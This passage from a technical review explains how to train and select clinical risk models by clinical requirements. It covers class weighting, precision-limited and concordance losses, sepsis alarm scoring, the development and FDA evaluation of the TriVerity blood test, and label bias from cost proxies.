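$$\widetilde{TP}=\sum_{i\ \text{sick}}\sigma\!\left(\frac{p_i-t}{\tau}\right)$$

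Here *τ* determines how abruptly the S-shaped function σ rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose the threshold is 10% and a woman with cancer has a predicted risk of 6%. With *τ* = 0.02, she adds 0.12 to the surrogate count, and 0.18 if her predicted risk rises to 7%, so the slope is large enough for training to use. With *τ* = 0.005, the surrogate is much closer to the real count, but the same rise in predicted risk adds only 0.002, which is too little to have much effect on training. With *τ* = 0.1, the surrogate counts her as 0.40 of a detected case at 6%, although the clinic would miss her. A developer who puts a count into the loss always has to compromise between matching the real count closely and keeping a usable slope.

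### Weighting the classes

The simplest change to the loss needs no new surrogate. It multiplies the cross-entropy of every sick patient by a weight *w*:

$$L_w=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,w\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

Developers often set *w* to the number of healthy patients for each sick patient, which gives the balanced cross-entropy of the twin detector. They may also want *w* to reflect that a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

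As with balanced cross-entropy, if a model fits the data well, weighting positive cases by *w* multiplies everyone's predicted odds by *w*. Training with a weight of 9 and flagging everyone above 50% is therefore the same as training normally and flagging everyone above 10%. The weight can make a difference only if the model fits imperfectly. In that case, it shifts the Schervish weights towards low thresholds but doesn't concentrate them on the threshold the clinic uses.

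Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested three ways of balancing the training data before fitting a logistic regression. Undersampling discards healthy patients, oversampling repeats sick ones, and SMOTE creates synthetic sick patients by interpolating between real ones. They did not test class weights, but adding three copies of a patient's record has the same effect on the training loss as giving that patient a weight of four, so the oversampling results should largely apply to class weights too.

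They fitted the models to 2,695 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, of whom 19% had a malignant one, and tested them on 674 others. All the models had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80. Without correction, the predicted risks were about right on average. After correction, the predicted odds were roughly 3.7 to 4.5 times too high, close to the theoretical factor of 4.2 for this prevalence. A woman with a true risk of 10% would get a prediction of about 32%. If doctors referred women for specialised surgery at a predicted risk of 30% or more, using a corrected model would be worse than referring nobody.

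Lowering the uncorrected models' threshold from the default of 50% to 19% gave similar sensitivity and specificity to the corrected models, with no retraining. The corrections had appeared to help because, at the 50% threshold, the uncorrected models found only about 30% of the cancers, while the corrected models found 69% to 75%, with a specificity of 74% to 78%.

In simulations of 24 scenarios, each run 2,000 times, no correction raised the median AUC. Undersampling often lowered it, because it discards data. When 1% of patients had the disease, the corrected models overstated the odds about 90-fold or more. Recalibrating the models by fitting a single constant to the original training data removed this average error in nearly all scenarios. But van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that correcting and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if the correction improves discrimination.

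They studied only logistic regression, and flexible models might respond differently. *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on intensive-care records, sentences about drug side effects and bone X-rays. The team set each model's threshold to maximise F1 on validation data, so the default of 50% could not distort the comparison. Class weights raised the average F1 of three models, by 0.002 to 0.015, and lowered that of the other five. Oversampling raised it for four, with the largest gain, from 0.743 to 0.780, for BERT, a pretrained language model. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that oversampling and class weights consistently help powerful models. The team did not measure calibration.

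### Weighting patients near the threshold

Class weights depend on whether a patient is sick. Tailored Bayes, a method that Karapanagiotis, Benedetto and colleagues published in 2023 for errors with unequal costs, gives more weight to patients whose risk is close to the decision threshold, whether they are sick or healthy. A simple weight of this kind is

$$w_i=e^{-\lambda\,(r_i-p_t)^2}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is a first estimate of the patient's risk from an ordinary model and *λ* determines how quickly the weight falls with distance from the threshold. With a threshold of 10% and *λ* = 10, a patient with an estimated risk of 10% counts fully, one at 50% counts a fifth as much, and one at 80% counts less than a hundredth. Setting *λ* to 0 restores the ordinary fit.

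With these weights, unlike class weights, the true risks still give the lowest expected loss, because sick and healthy patients with the same characteristics get the same weight and the proportion who are ill is unchanged. The weights matter when the model is too simple to fit everyone. A logistic regression that fits a straight line to a curved relationship can be accurate for risks near 10% or near 80%, but perhaps not both. A clinic that acts at 10% does not need precise predictions for patients who are clearly above that threshold.

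The drawback is that the model learns from fewer patients. If most patients have risks far from the threshold, strong weights leave little data, and the fit may get worse even at the threshold. The first risk estimates may also be wrong, which would put the weight on the wrong patients. A developer can choose *λ* by cross-validated net benefit, but this makes selection noisy again. The weights should help less when the model is flexible and data are plentiful, because the model can then come close to the true risks everywhere.

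### A minimum precision

Some requirements are limits, such as a limit on false alarms in intensive care, where staff who hear too many begin to ignore alarms. Rath and Hughes (2022), in *Optimizing Early Warning Classifiers to Control False Alarms*, cite false alarm rates of 72% to 99% in clinical settings. They propose finding as many at-risk patients as possible while keeping precision above a minimum *α*.

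Precision is TP/(TP + FP), so requiring it to be at least *α* means that

$$TP\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,FP$$

With *α* = 0.9, there must be nine correct alarms for every false one. Training cannot follow a strict limit directly, so Rath and Hughes turn it into a penalty and minimise

$$-\widetilde{TP}+\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,\widetilde{FP}-\widetilde{TP}\right)$$

The penalty is zero while precision is high enough, so training only optimizes for finding more sick patients. Once precision falls too low, each additional false alarm increases the penalty.

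An earlier method used straight-line bounds as its surrogate, so a sick patient with a score far below the threshold subtracts a large amount from the estimated count of true positives. If a model clearly detects ten sick patients but gives four others scores of −3, the bound gives a count of 10 − 12 = −2. The precision limit then counts as violated during training, even if there are no false alarms. Rath and Hughes use S-shaped bounds, which stay positive and are closer to the real counts.

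They tested the method by predicting deaths in two collections of hospital records. MIMIC-III has 34,472 patient stays from a Boston hospital, about 9.5% of which ended in death, and eICU has 72,670 stays from 59 American critical care units, about 8.2% of which ended in death. They required a precision of at least 0.9. Their method had the best sensitivity on the test patients in both collections, with improvements of 3% to 15%, and fewer than 10% of its alarms were false.

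This limit is very strict. *Partial VOROS* (2025) expresses a minimum precision as a line on the ROC plot. At a prevalence *π*, a model meets the limit if

$$\text{sensitivity}\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha\,(1-\pi)}{(1-\alpha)\,\pi}\times\text{false positive rate}$$

For MIMIC-III and a precision of 0.9, the factor is about 86, so a model that finds half of the patients who die must have a specificity of at least 99.4%. Ordinary cross-entropy gives no special weight to this small corner of the ROC plot. A different loss could therefore plausibly produce a large gain here, but that gain may not carry over to lower precision requirements.

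Changing only the threshold after training is not always enough. In the earlier example, model A's high-risk group has 50 patients, 45 of them sick, which gives a precision of exactly 90%. Model B's high-risk group has a precision of 28%, and no threshold can raise it. But a developer who had trained both models could select A. Training on the precision limit is necessary only when no candidate reaches the required precision, as A does.

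A minimum precision also differs from a threshold probability. If a model's 40 highest-scoring patients are all sick, it can flag ten more, only five of them sick, and still have a precision of 90%. Among those ten, the clinic accepts one false alarm per case, whereas a threshold probability of 90% would allow only one for every nine cases. A minimum precision therefore suits a clinic that wants to limit its overall burden of false alarms, but it does not reflect how harmful each one is.

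### Training on the order of survival times

Survival models predict the time to an event such as death or a relapse. Developers usually judge them by concordance, which depends only on the order of the patients' risk scores, but train them on a likelihood, most commonly the Cox partial likelihood. At each death, this likelihood compares the risk score of the patient who died with the scores of everyone still under observation. It depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order, so multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the loss but not the concordance.

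Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Value-Monotonicity Matters*, study a loss that approximates concordance directly. They take all pairs in which patient *i* is known to have had the event before patient *j*, and average

$$\sigma\!\left(-\frac{f_i-f_j}{\tau}\right)$$

over them, where *f* is the risk score and *τ* is 0.1. A correctly ordered pair whose scores differ by 0.5 adds 0.007, and a wrongly ordered one adds 0.993, so the average is close to the share of pairs in the wrong order, or one minus the concordance.

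They trained the same networks with this and several other losses on 18 datasets, including CT, MRI, pathology and tables of patient data, using five-fold cross-validation and three random seeds. They also measured the rank correlation between validation loss and validation concordance over the second half of training, where a value of 1 means that concordance rose whenever the loss fell.

| Patients | Concordance, Cox loss | Concordance, new loss | Correlation, Cox loss | Correlation, new loss |
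|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and neck cancer, CT and PET | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Colorectal liver metastases, CT | 0.586 | 0.607 | 0.23 | 0.97 |
| Glioma, MRI | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Glioblastoma, MRI | 0.610 | 0.634 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Pathology, mean of 4 datasets | 0.679 | 0.671 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Tables, mean of 10 datasets | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Across all the likelihood-based and other standard losses, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.53. The high correlation for the new loss is expected because that loss is a smoothed version of the metric on the same patients. Chen, Wang and Wang caution that the correlation mostly reflects noise once concordance has levelled off, so the low correlations are less worrying than they look.

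Their other measure, selection regret, is more useful. It is the test concordance lost by choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss instead of the one with the highest validation concordance. For the new loss, it never exceeded 0.011. For the others, it was small on average but exceeded 0.02 on one to eight of the 18 datasets, depending on the loss. The largest regrets were 0.08 for DeepHit, which combines a likelihood with a ranking term, and 0.11 for TripleSurv, which also trains partly on rankings.

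These figures are also relevant to Delahunt and colleagues' proposal, because they measure the gain on test data from keeping a standard training loss and selecting by the target metric. The gain was usually small but occasionally large, and a developer could not have told from the validation loss which case applied. Concordance measures only ranking, so the result does not show how well selecting by a metric based on a specific clinical decision would work.

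Chen, Wang and Wang argue that the new loss saves developers from computing concordance at every epoch, which they consider too computationally demanding for large imaging models. This argument is not very convincing, because computing the validation loss already requires running the model on the validation patients, and comparing the resulting scores takes little extra time for datasets of 197 to 9,105 patients.

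Every model in the table was selected by validation concordance, so the table shows how much the new loss adds once the selection criterion is right. Compared with the Cox loss, the new loss changed concordance by between −0.008 and +0.024. The paper describes the new loss as matching the standard ones. Calibration was also similar after a standard method converted the risk scores into survival probabilities.

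Combining the two aims by adding a likelihood term to the new loss did not work. The correlation fell to 0.3 or less, concordance did not improve overall, and calibration on the tabular data became much worse.

### Rewarding timely sepsis alarms

The value of an alarm can also depend on when it comes. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, becomes more dangerous with every hour of delayed treatment. *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes the PhysioNet challenge, a public competition to write algorithms that would either raise or withhold an alarm for each intensive-care patient every hour.

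An alarm earned points from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis until 3 hours after it, with the most at 6 hours before. Silence cost increasingly many points from 6 hours before onset. Alarms for patients who never developed sepsis cost a little, as did alarms that came too early. The organisers added up the points over all patients and hours and rescaled the total:

$$U_{\text{norm}}=\frac{U_{\text{total}}-U_{\text{silent}}}{U_{\text{best}}-U_{\text{silent}}}$$

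A perfect algorithm scores 1, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0.

This score is easier to train on than precision or concordance because it is a sum over separate hourly decisions. Let Δ be the points for an alarm in a given hour minus the points for silence. A wrong decision loses |Δ| points, so maximising the score means minimising the total |Δ| over wrong decisions. *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry, 2019) proves this for a general family of such scores. It uses weighted cross-entropy for training because the gradient of that total is zero almost everywhere.

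The winning team, Morrill, Kormilitzin and colleagues, trained boosted trees to predict Δ itself, using the mean squared error, in *Utilisation of the Signature Method to Identify the Early Onset of Sepsis*. The best prediction under this loss is the expected value of Δ, and an alarm is worthwhile whenever that is positive. Suppose a correct alarm gains 1 point over silence and a false one loses 0.05. The expected gain is then positive if the probability of approaching sepsis is above 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. This threshold depends on the points, so it changes from hour to hour as the value of an alarm changes.

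The team also chose its hyperparameters by the competition score, so it used the score for both training and selection. It reports that training on the score instead of the original yes-or-no labels improved results significantly, as did an extensive hyperparameter search, but it gives no figure for either. It does give cross-validation scores for different sets of input variables. A model given only the patient's time in intensive care scored 0.282. Using the 40 original variables raised this to 0.389, and adding variables derived from them raised it to 0.434.

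On the hidden test data, the winner scored 0.360 overall, ahead of 0.345 for the second team. Although the loss was built around timing, the median correct alarm came 25 hours before onset at an operating point that Morrill and colleagues examined, far earlier than the 6 to 12 hours the organisers had asked for.

The competition also showed that a model's utility score can fall sharply at a new hospital. The winner scored 0.433 and 0.434 on new patients from the two hospital systems that had supplied training data, but −0.123 at a third, which is worse than never raising an alarm. The other top-five teams also scored below zero there. Algorithms with a high AUC at the first hospital tended to have a high AUC at the third (a rank correlation of 0.938), but their utility scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.033). This suggests that the alarm thresholds transferred less well than the ranking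 of patients. Reyna and colleagues consider it an advantage of the utility score that it revealed a failure the AUC did not.

### Training or selection

Training on the requirement needs more data than selecting by it. A batch of 64 stays from MIMIC-III contains about six deaths, too few to estimate a precision of 0.9, whereas a selection criterion uses all the validation patients. The difference is larger when the requirement applies to patients but the model takes images or cells as input, because a patient-level loss gives up the many training examples that object-level training relies on. The developer also still needs validation patients to choose *τ*, *λ* and a stopping point.

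It is also less stable. Chen, Su and colleagues trained five neural networks on a smooth surrogate for F1 and compared them with the same networks trained on cross-entropy:

| Network and data | F1, cross-entropy | F1, trained on F1 | AUC, cross-entropy | AUC, trained on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, intensive-care records | 0.718 | 0.688 | 0.959 | 0.871 |
| BiLSTM, text | 0.567 | 0.450 | 0.897 | 0.798 |
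| BERT, text | 0.743 | 0.781 | 0.970 | 0.900 |
| DenseNet, X-rays | 0.750 | 0.734 | 0.866 | 0.861 |
| DINOv2, X-rays | 0.725 | 0.733 | 0.859 | 0.825 |

Training on F1 raised F1 in only two of the five networks. In the first three rows, the AUC also varied more than seven times as much between repeated runs. Even the gain for BERT may be only partly due to the new loss. The team selected each version by its own validation loss, so the ordinary BERT might have done better if they had selected it by F1.

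The AUC fell in all five networks, which matters if the requirement later changes. A network trained for one operating point may rank patients poorly at others, so a clinic that moves from 90% to 95% specificity may need a new network. A developer who instead selects among saved checkpoints can compute the new criterion on them within minutes, although the best checkpoint may still not meet the requirement.

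Whether calibration can be corrected after training depends on the loss. Adding a constant to the predicted log-odds largely corrects the average error caused by class weights, and risk scores trained on concordance can be converted to probabilities. A loss that approximates a count at one threshold, such as the number of false positives, causes a more serious problem. It does little to separate patients just above the threshold from those far above it, and recalibration cannot restore a ranking the model never learned.

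For most projects, it therefore makes sense to start with ordinary cross-entropy, select by the clinical metric and recalibrate. A new training loss is worth trying when even the best candidate misses the clinical requirement by more than sampling noise could explain, particularly if the model is simple or the requirement calls for very high sensitivity or specificity. To find out whether the new loss helped, the developer has to use the same clinical metric to select among the models trained with each loss, then compare the selected models on patients used for neither training nor selection.

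## How to turn a clinical requirement into a selection rule

A program can choose between candidate models only after someone has turned the clinic's requirement into a number, whichever loss was used to train them. Delahunt and colleagues do this by combining the clinical minimum with the rule that turns model outputs into a decision about a patient. After ranking the candidates, developers have to recalibrate the chosen model, set its threshold and test it, and a mistake at any of these stages can undo the benefit of a good choice.

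### The procedure in nine steps

1. State the decision and who makes it. "Detect eye disease" is too vague, while "a nurse decides whether to refer the patient to an eye clinic" is specific enough.
2. Write down how the model's outputs lead to that decision. Include how to combine several images of one patient and what to do if an image is unreadable.
3. Obtain the minimum acceptable performance from clinicians, guidelines or regulators. Besides consulting clinicians, Delahunt and colleagues based the targets for their ultrasound project on strategy documents by groups such as the Gates Foundation and on the project's stage on the way to regulatory approval.
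4. Define the figure of merit as a function that takes scores and patient records and returns one number. Decide now how to treat ties.
5. Save the score of every validation patient at every checkpoint. Standard software usually records only the loss, so this takes a small function that runs after each epoch, or a second pass with each saved checkpoint.
6. Remove the candidates that break a fixed limit, and rank the rest by the figure of merit.
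7. Recalibrate the winner.
8. Set its threshold on patients who played no part in the ranking.
9. Test it once, on untouched patients, against criteria written down beforehand.

If there are too few patients for separate groups, nested cross-validation can replace the fixed split.

### An invented eye-screening programme

Suppose a programme screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. A nurse takes two photographs of each eye, and a network scores each photograph. The nurse refers the patient to an eye clinic if the highest of the four scores is above the threshold, or if the photographs are unreadable. Both kinds of referral count as positive results, because both use an appointment.

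Of every 1,000 people screened, 80 need treatment, and the eye clinic has 160 appointments. Its doctors want the programme to find at least 85% of the 80, or 68 people. Finding 68 leaves 92 appointments for healthy people, which is 10% of the other 920, so the specificity has to be at least 90%. The doctors say they would accept about ten unnecessary referrals to find one more case. They also want at least 95% of patients to get the same result if the nurse repeats the photographs.

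The figure of merit is therefore per-patient sensitivity at 90% specificity, with a limit on disagreement between repeat photographs. The developers decide in advance to treat candidates within two percentage points of the best as tied, and to choose between them by per-patient log loss after recalibration, which is less noisy than sensitivity.

They have 10,000 patients, 8% of whom need treatment. They use 4,000 for training, 2,000 for selection, 1,500 for recalibration and the threshold, and 2,500 for the test. The nurse has photographed 200 of the selection patients twice. Three hyperparameter settings and 30 epochs give 90 checkpoints, including these four:

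| Checkpoint | Validation loss per photograph | Cases found at 90% specificity | Same result on repeat photographs | Recalibrated loss per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.112 | 133 of 160 (83%) | 97% | 0.163 |
| Q | 0.131 | 142 of 160 (89%) | 96% | 0.161 |
| R | 0.118 | 141 of 160 (88%) | 96% | 0.155 |
| S | 0.139 | 145 of 160 (91%) | 91% | 0.152 |

Validation loss would select P, which falls below the minimum sensitivity. S finds the most cases but exceeds the limit on repeat photographs. Q and R differ by one patient, so they count as tied, and the developers choose R because it has the lower recalibrated loss.

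The highest score R gives any of a patient's four photographs tends to overstate the patient's risk, because taking the highest favours photographs that the network happens to overrate. To convert this score into a risk, the developers fit a slope and a constant on the 1,500 separate patients. A score of 0.30, for example, becomes a risk of 22%.

They set the threshold on the same 1,500 patients, 1,380 of whom are healthy. A threshold that gave exactly 90% specificity here would give less than that on new patients about half the time, so they aim for 91%. The resulting threshold is a risk of about 10%, which equates one missed case with nine unnecessary referrals, close to the ten the doctors had named. If the threshold had come out at 30%, the clinic would have had too few appointments for the patients its doctors wanted to see, and no choice of checkpoint could have fixed that.

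On the test patients, R finds 174 of 200 cases (87%) and wrongly refers 216 of 2,300 healthy people, a specificity of 90.6%. It refers 156 people per 1,000, which the clinic can handle. But the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 82% to 91%. R passes if the sensitivity criterion applies to the observed value, but fails if it applies to the lower end of the interval. For R to pass the stricter version with the same observed sensitivity, the test set would need well over 1,000 sick patients. The developers have to choose between the two versions before the test, because choosing afterwards would mean deciding whether R passes.

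### A single metric, a limit or a weighted sum

Ranking by a single metric is the simplest rule, and it suits a clinic with one overriding need. It typically fails by selecting a model that does badly on something the metric leaves out. Without the limit on how often a result may change when the nurse retakes the photographs, the developers would have chosen S, which changes its result for one patient in eleven.

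A limit prevents this if the requirement has a fixed minimum. The usual problem is that some candidates pass by luck. A checkpoint whose true agreement on repeat photographs is 93% would still reach 95% among 200 patients about one time in six. With 90 checkpoints, a few such candidates may get through, and ranking by sensitivity afterward does not screen them out. With 800 repeat patients, the chance of a lucky pass would be less than one in fifty. Developers who cannot collect more data can set the limit a little higher than the clinic needs.

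A limit also makes it plain when no candidate is good enough, whereas a ranking without limits always produces a winner.

A weighted sum, such as the composite that Weinreich and colleagues used for ALS, allows a gain on one measure to make up for a loss on another, even a loss that the clinic would refuse. The ranking also depends on how developers put the measures on a common scale. Suppose they rescale sensitivity and agreement so that the worst candidate scores 0 on each and the best scores 1, then add the two. Q comes first with 1.58, and S scores 1.00. Now they add a useless fifth checkpoint, with a sensitivity of 84% and an agreement of 50%. This stretches the scale for agreement, so the gap between S's 91% and Q's 96% has much less effect on the total. S moves into first place with 1.87, ahead of Q with 1.73.

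Fixed scales avoid this reversal, but someone still has to decide how many points of agreement are worth one point of sensitivity, and few clinicians have a considered answer. Net benefit is also a weighted sum, but doctors can judge its weight, which is the number of unnecessary interventions they would accept to find one case. Where doctors cannot judge the weights, it is safer to set limits on all but one of the measures.

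### How a company selected a sepsis test

TriVerity, a commercial blood test from Inflammatix, combines all three kinds of rule. It is for emergency patients who may have a serious infection. It measures 29 messenger RNAs, molecules that indicate which genes are active in blood cells, and returns separate scores for bacterial infection, viral infection and severe illness. Each score falls into one of five bands, from Very Low to Very High. *Development of Machine Learning Classifiers for Blood-based Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Buturović, Mayhew and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company chose the models.

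They tuned seven kinds of classifier by five-fold cross-validation, keeping all samples from one study in the same fold. This penalised models that had learned the peculiarities of a particular hospital or laboratory. They ranked hyperparameter settings by AUC, using a three-class version for the type of infection. They write that they would ideally have ranked candidates by the sensitivity and specificity of the finished test, but those depend on thresholds, which they did not think a program could set without human help.

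The team also faced a mismatch between its training data and the finished test, which AUC does not measure. About 98% of the training samples came from microarrays, an older laboratory technology, while the test would run on the company's own instrument, Myrna. Development took about six years, and Myrna produced its first data only about six months before the design was final. For most of development, the team used a commercial instrument, NanoString, as a stand-in.

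The team therefore measured some blood samples on both instruments and compared each candidate's probabilities between the two. If the correlation was below a fixed minimum, they rejected the candidate, however accurate it was. Later they added repeated measurements on Myrna, so that the filter also tested whether a patient would get a similar result twice. Because the filter needs only pairs of measurements, not diagnoses, a fairly small number of samples was enough.

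AUC alone would have missed large differences in agreement. In one comparison, a support vector machine and LightGBM both had a validation AUC of 0.83, but their correlations between instruments were 0.95 and 0.88. The team also ran the search with and without the filter, using a minimum correlation of 0.92:

| Classifier for type of infection | Correlation for bacterial infection, without and with filter | Validation AUC, without and with filter |
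|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.891, 0.942 | 0.834, 0.832 |
| Logistic regression | 0.939, 0.938 | 0.833, 0.834 |

For the neural network, the filter greatly improved agreement between instruments and lowered AUC by 0.002, well below the 0.01 that Buturović and colleagues consider clinically significant. The company eventually chose logistic regression, whose results agreed well even without the filter, so the filter was mainly a safeguard in the finished product.

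### Setting the five bands

Sensitivity and specificity describe a test with two possible results. For a test with five, Buturović and colleagues computed a likelihood ratio for each band. If *x<sub>i</sub>* of the *X* patients with the disease and *y<sub>i</sub>* of the *Y* patients without it fall into band *i*, then

$$LR_i=\frac{x_i/X}{y_i/Y}$$

A doctor multiplies the odds of disease before the test by the likelihood ratio to get the odds afterwards. *Clinical validation of an AI-based blood testing device for diagnosis and prognosis* (Liesenfeld, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that followed, in which 165 of 460 patients with a bacterial infection scored Very High, as did 12 of 269 patients without one. The likelihood ratio for a Very High score is 0.359/0.045, or 8.0. Such a score raises a 30% probability of bacterial infection to 78%.

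Likelihood ratio alone is a poor basis for choosing thresholds, because it tends to rise as the top band shrinks to a few extreme patients. The Very High band for severity had a likelihood ratio of 11.3 in the trial, but it contained only 18 of the 122 patients who became severely ill. The team therefore also set a target for coverage, the share of patients who fall into the two outer bands, where a result is most informative.

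Each score needs four thresholds to separate its five bands. The team searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of thresholds. It rates each set by how close it comes to the targets for coverage and for the likelihood ratios of the lowest and highest bands. It then keeps the best fifth, recombines and slightly alters the better sets to make new ones, and repeats. Coverage affects the rating only when it is below its target, so the rating is a composite that treats the coverage target as a minimum.

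Before the final version, the team adjusted the thresholds by hand to improve the balance between the clinical statistics. The rating evidently did not include everything they wanted, a common weakness of composite ratings.

The team considered setting aside separate samples for the thresholds but worried about wasting data. They proposed that developers first set and evaluate the thresholds on the same samples, then repeat the exercise with cross-validation. If the two results differ by a clinically insignificant amount, the developers use all the samples for both setting and evaluating the thresholds. This seems reasonable for four thresholds and several hundred samples, as long as someone defines "clinically insignificant" before seeing the difference.

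Buturović and colleagues pooled the training and validation samples for the final fit, mainly so that the models could learn from the target instrument. This left no development data for testing the finished models, so an independent test required new patients.

### How far TriVerity is a precedent

According to the 2024 manuscript, the TriVerity project ranked its candidates by ordinary AUC and applied a regulatory constraint as a separate filter. Buturović and colleagues justify the filter by the change of instrument and by patient safety. Delahunt and colleagues, who cite TriVerity as their only precedent, describe it slightly differently, writing that the project built the constraint into the metric that guided its optimiser.

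The project is a good precedent for ranking without validation loss and for enforcing a practical requirement during the search instead of checking it at the end. It is a weaker precedent for ranking by a clinical figure of merit, which the team wanted to do but considered impractical. They could perhaps have run the genetic algorithm for every candidate and ranked candidates by the resulting rating, but this would have required more computation and made the criterion noisier. A test with a single threshold avoids this difficulty because the required specificity determines the threshold.

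Nor does TriVerity provide evidence that the approach selects better models. Buturović and colleagues do not report which candidates validation loss would have chosen.

### The trial and the market

The trial, SEPSIS-SHIELD, enrolled patients at 22 emergency departments, 21 in the United States, and obtained valid results for 1,222. Physicians who did not know the test results reviewed each case and decided whether the patient had had a bacterial or viral infection. They were certain about 729 patients and had to choose the more likely answer for the rest. The table compares the trial's likelihood ratios with those from development. Severity depends on the treatment a patient received, not the diagnosis, so it has only one trial figure.

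| Score and band | Development | Trial, certain diagnoses | Trial, all evaluable patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial, Very High | 7.6 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Bacterial, Very Low | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| Viral, Very High | 9.6 | 40.9 | 20.0 |
| Viral, Very Low | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Severity, Very High | 8.9 | | 11.3 |
| Severity, Very Low | 0.16 | | 0.22 |

For patients whose diagnosis was certain, the bands worked at least as well as they had in development. When the uncertain cases were included, the bacterial score's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.76. Some of that drop may come from wrong diagnoses, but doctors most need a test when the diagnosis is uncertain.

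This difference in likelihood ratio can affect treatment. Liesenfeld and colleagues cite a survey in which American clinicians would, on average, start antibiotics at a 69% probability of infection. For a patient whose probability starts at 30%, a Very High score raises it to 78% if the likelihood ratio is 8.0, but only to 69% if the ratio is 5.2.

The article lists sensitivities of 97.2% for the Very Low bacterial band and 81.5% for the Low band, and suggests that doctors treat both as ruling out infection. Each sensitivity accounts only for the infections within its own band. Together the two bands contained 98 of the 460 bacterial infections, so a doctor who withheld antibiotics from everyone in them would have treated only 79% of the infected patients. A developer who selects models by a separate figure of merit for each band could overlook this. The developer can catch it in the second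 step of the procedure, by writing down what happens to the patient after each result.

Another mismatch was that Inflammatix developed the severity score to predict death within 30 days, but the trial judged it by whether patients needed a ventilator, drugs to maintain blood pressure or dialysis within seven days. The AUC hardly changed (0.79 in development and 0.78 in the trial), so one endpoint turned out to be a usable substitute for the other.

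The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the test on 10 January 2025, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. That August, Inflammatix (2025) announced that Medicare would pay hospitals extra for using it in the 2026 fiscal year. The trial did not change anyone's treatment, so whether the test benefits patients is still unknown. Liesenfeld and colleagues reported in September 2025 that interventional studies were under way.

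### What the regulator wanted fixed in advance

The FDA regulates TriVerity under a rule specific to devices that help assess patients with suspected sepsis. Innolitics' *TriVerity* page reproduces the regulation and the agency's decision summary. A company has to state what the device measures, for which patients and for what clinical purpose. It must submit the original study protocol, including a statistical analysis plan defined beforehand, and show adequate performance against a well-accepted comparator. The user instructions must explain how to interpret the results and give the acceptance criteria.

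The regulation gives no minimum sensitivity, specificity or likelihood ratio that a developer could copy into a figure of merit. Inflammatix discussed its study plan and analysis with the FDA in detail. It could also learn from the FDA's earlier clearance of SeptiCyte RAPID, a similar test for intensive care, which Buturović and colleagues cite for the principle that likelihood ratios should rise from each band to the next. The FDA's summary for TriVerity reports that the test's likelihood ratios rose in this way and that the 80% confidence intervals of non-adjacent bands did not overlap.

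The FDA and the company emphasised different endpoints. The FDA based its main evaluation of the infection scores on all 1,222 patients and called the analysis of patients whose diagnosis was certain supplementary. Liesenfeld and colleagues present that analysis as the primary endpoint. The likelihood ratio of a Very High bacterial score is 5.2 across all patients and 8.0 among those with a certain diagnosis, so a developer who selects models on clear-cut cases may be using an easier test than the regulator will.

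Innolitics lists the acceptance criterion for reproducibility as a standard deviation below 5.5 points for each score. The scale runs from 0 to 50, and each band covers about ten points. At that limit, if errors are normally distributed, a patient whose true score is in the centre of the Moderate band would land in another band about a third of the time. The FDA's summary describes a study of this variation at three laboratories, with 90 runs for each sample. Filtering models on repeated measurements during tuning, as Inflammatix did, prepares for this kind of requirement in a way that selecting by AUC cannot.

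The regulation requires a comparison group of people without symptoms who resemble the intended patients in age, sex, race and ethnicity, but it does not list subgroups for which a company must show accuracy. The decision summary still reports results by race, ethnicity, immune status, coronavirus infection and reason for enrolment. The bacterial score had an AUC of 0.76 for both Black and white patients, but there were too few Asian and Native American patients to assess separately. Because the analysis plan has to exist before the study, developers should use it to name the subgroups that matter, and they should enrol enough patients from each.

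The FDA also regulates later changes to the device. Some companies agree with the agency in advance on how they may modify a device after clearance, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA record shows no authorised plan for TriVerity, so Inflammatix cannot rely on one if it later finds better thresholds.

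## Problems that a better metric on the same data cannot fix

A carefully designed selection rule can still pick a model that does little to help patients. Developers compute every criterion, from log loss to sensitivity at 90% specificity, on the same validation patients. Changing the criterion does not help if those patients' labels measure the wrong thing, if the patients differ from those at the hospital that will use the model, or if acting on the model's predictions does not benefit patients.

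### Labels that measure cost instead of illness

Some American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs and use commercial algorithms to allocate the limited places. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm that predicted patients' future health-care costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients.

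The algorithm was good at predicting costs, the task its developers had set, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that it did so equally well for both groups. But Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate is for removing the whole disparity, and training on a different label might achieve less.

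A hypothetical example shows why no metric would have revealed the problem. Suppose 100 patients are seriously ill. The 50 with good access to care cost $20,000 a year each to treat, and the 50 with poor access cost $11,000 each. Another 50 patients are moderately ill, have good access and cost $12,000 each. Everyone else costs less. The programme has 100 places, so the developers label the 100 most expensive patients as positive and compare two models that each flag 100 people.

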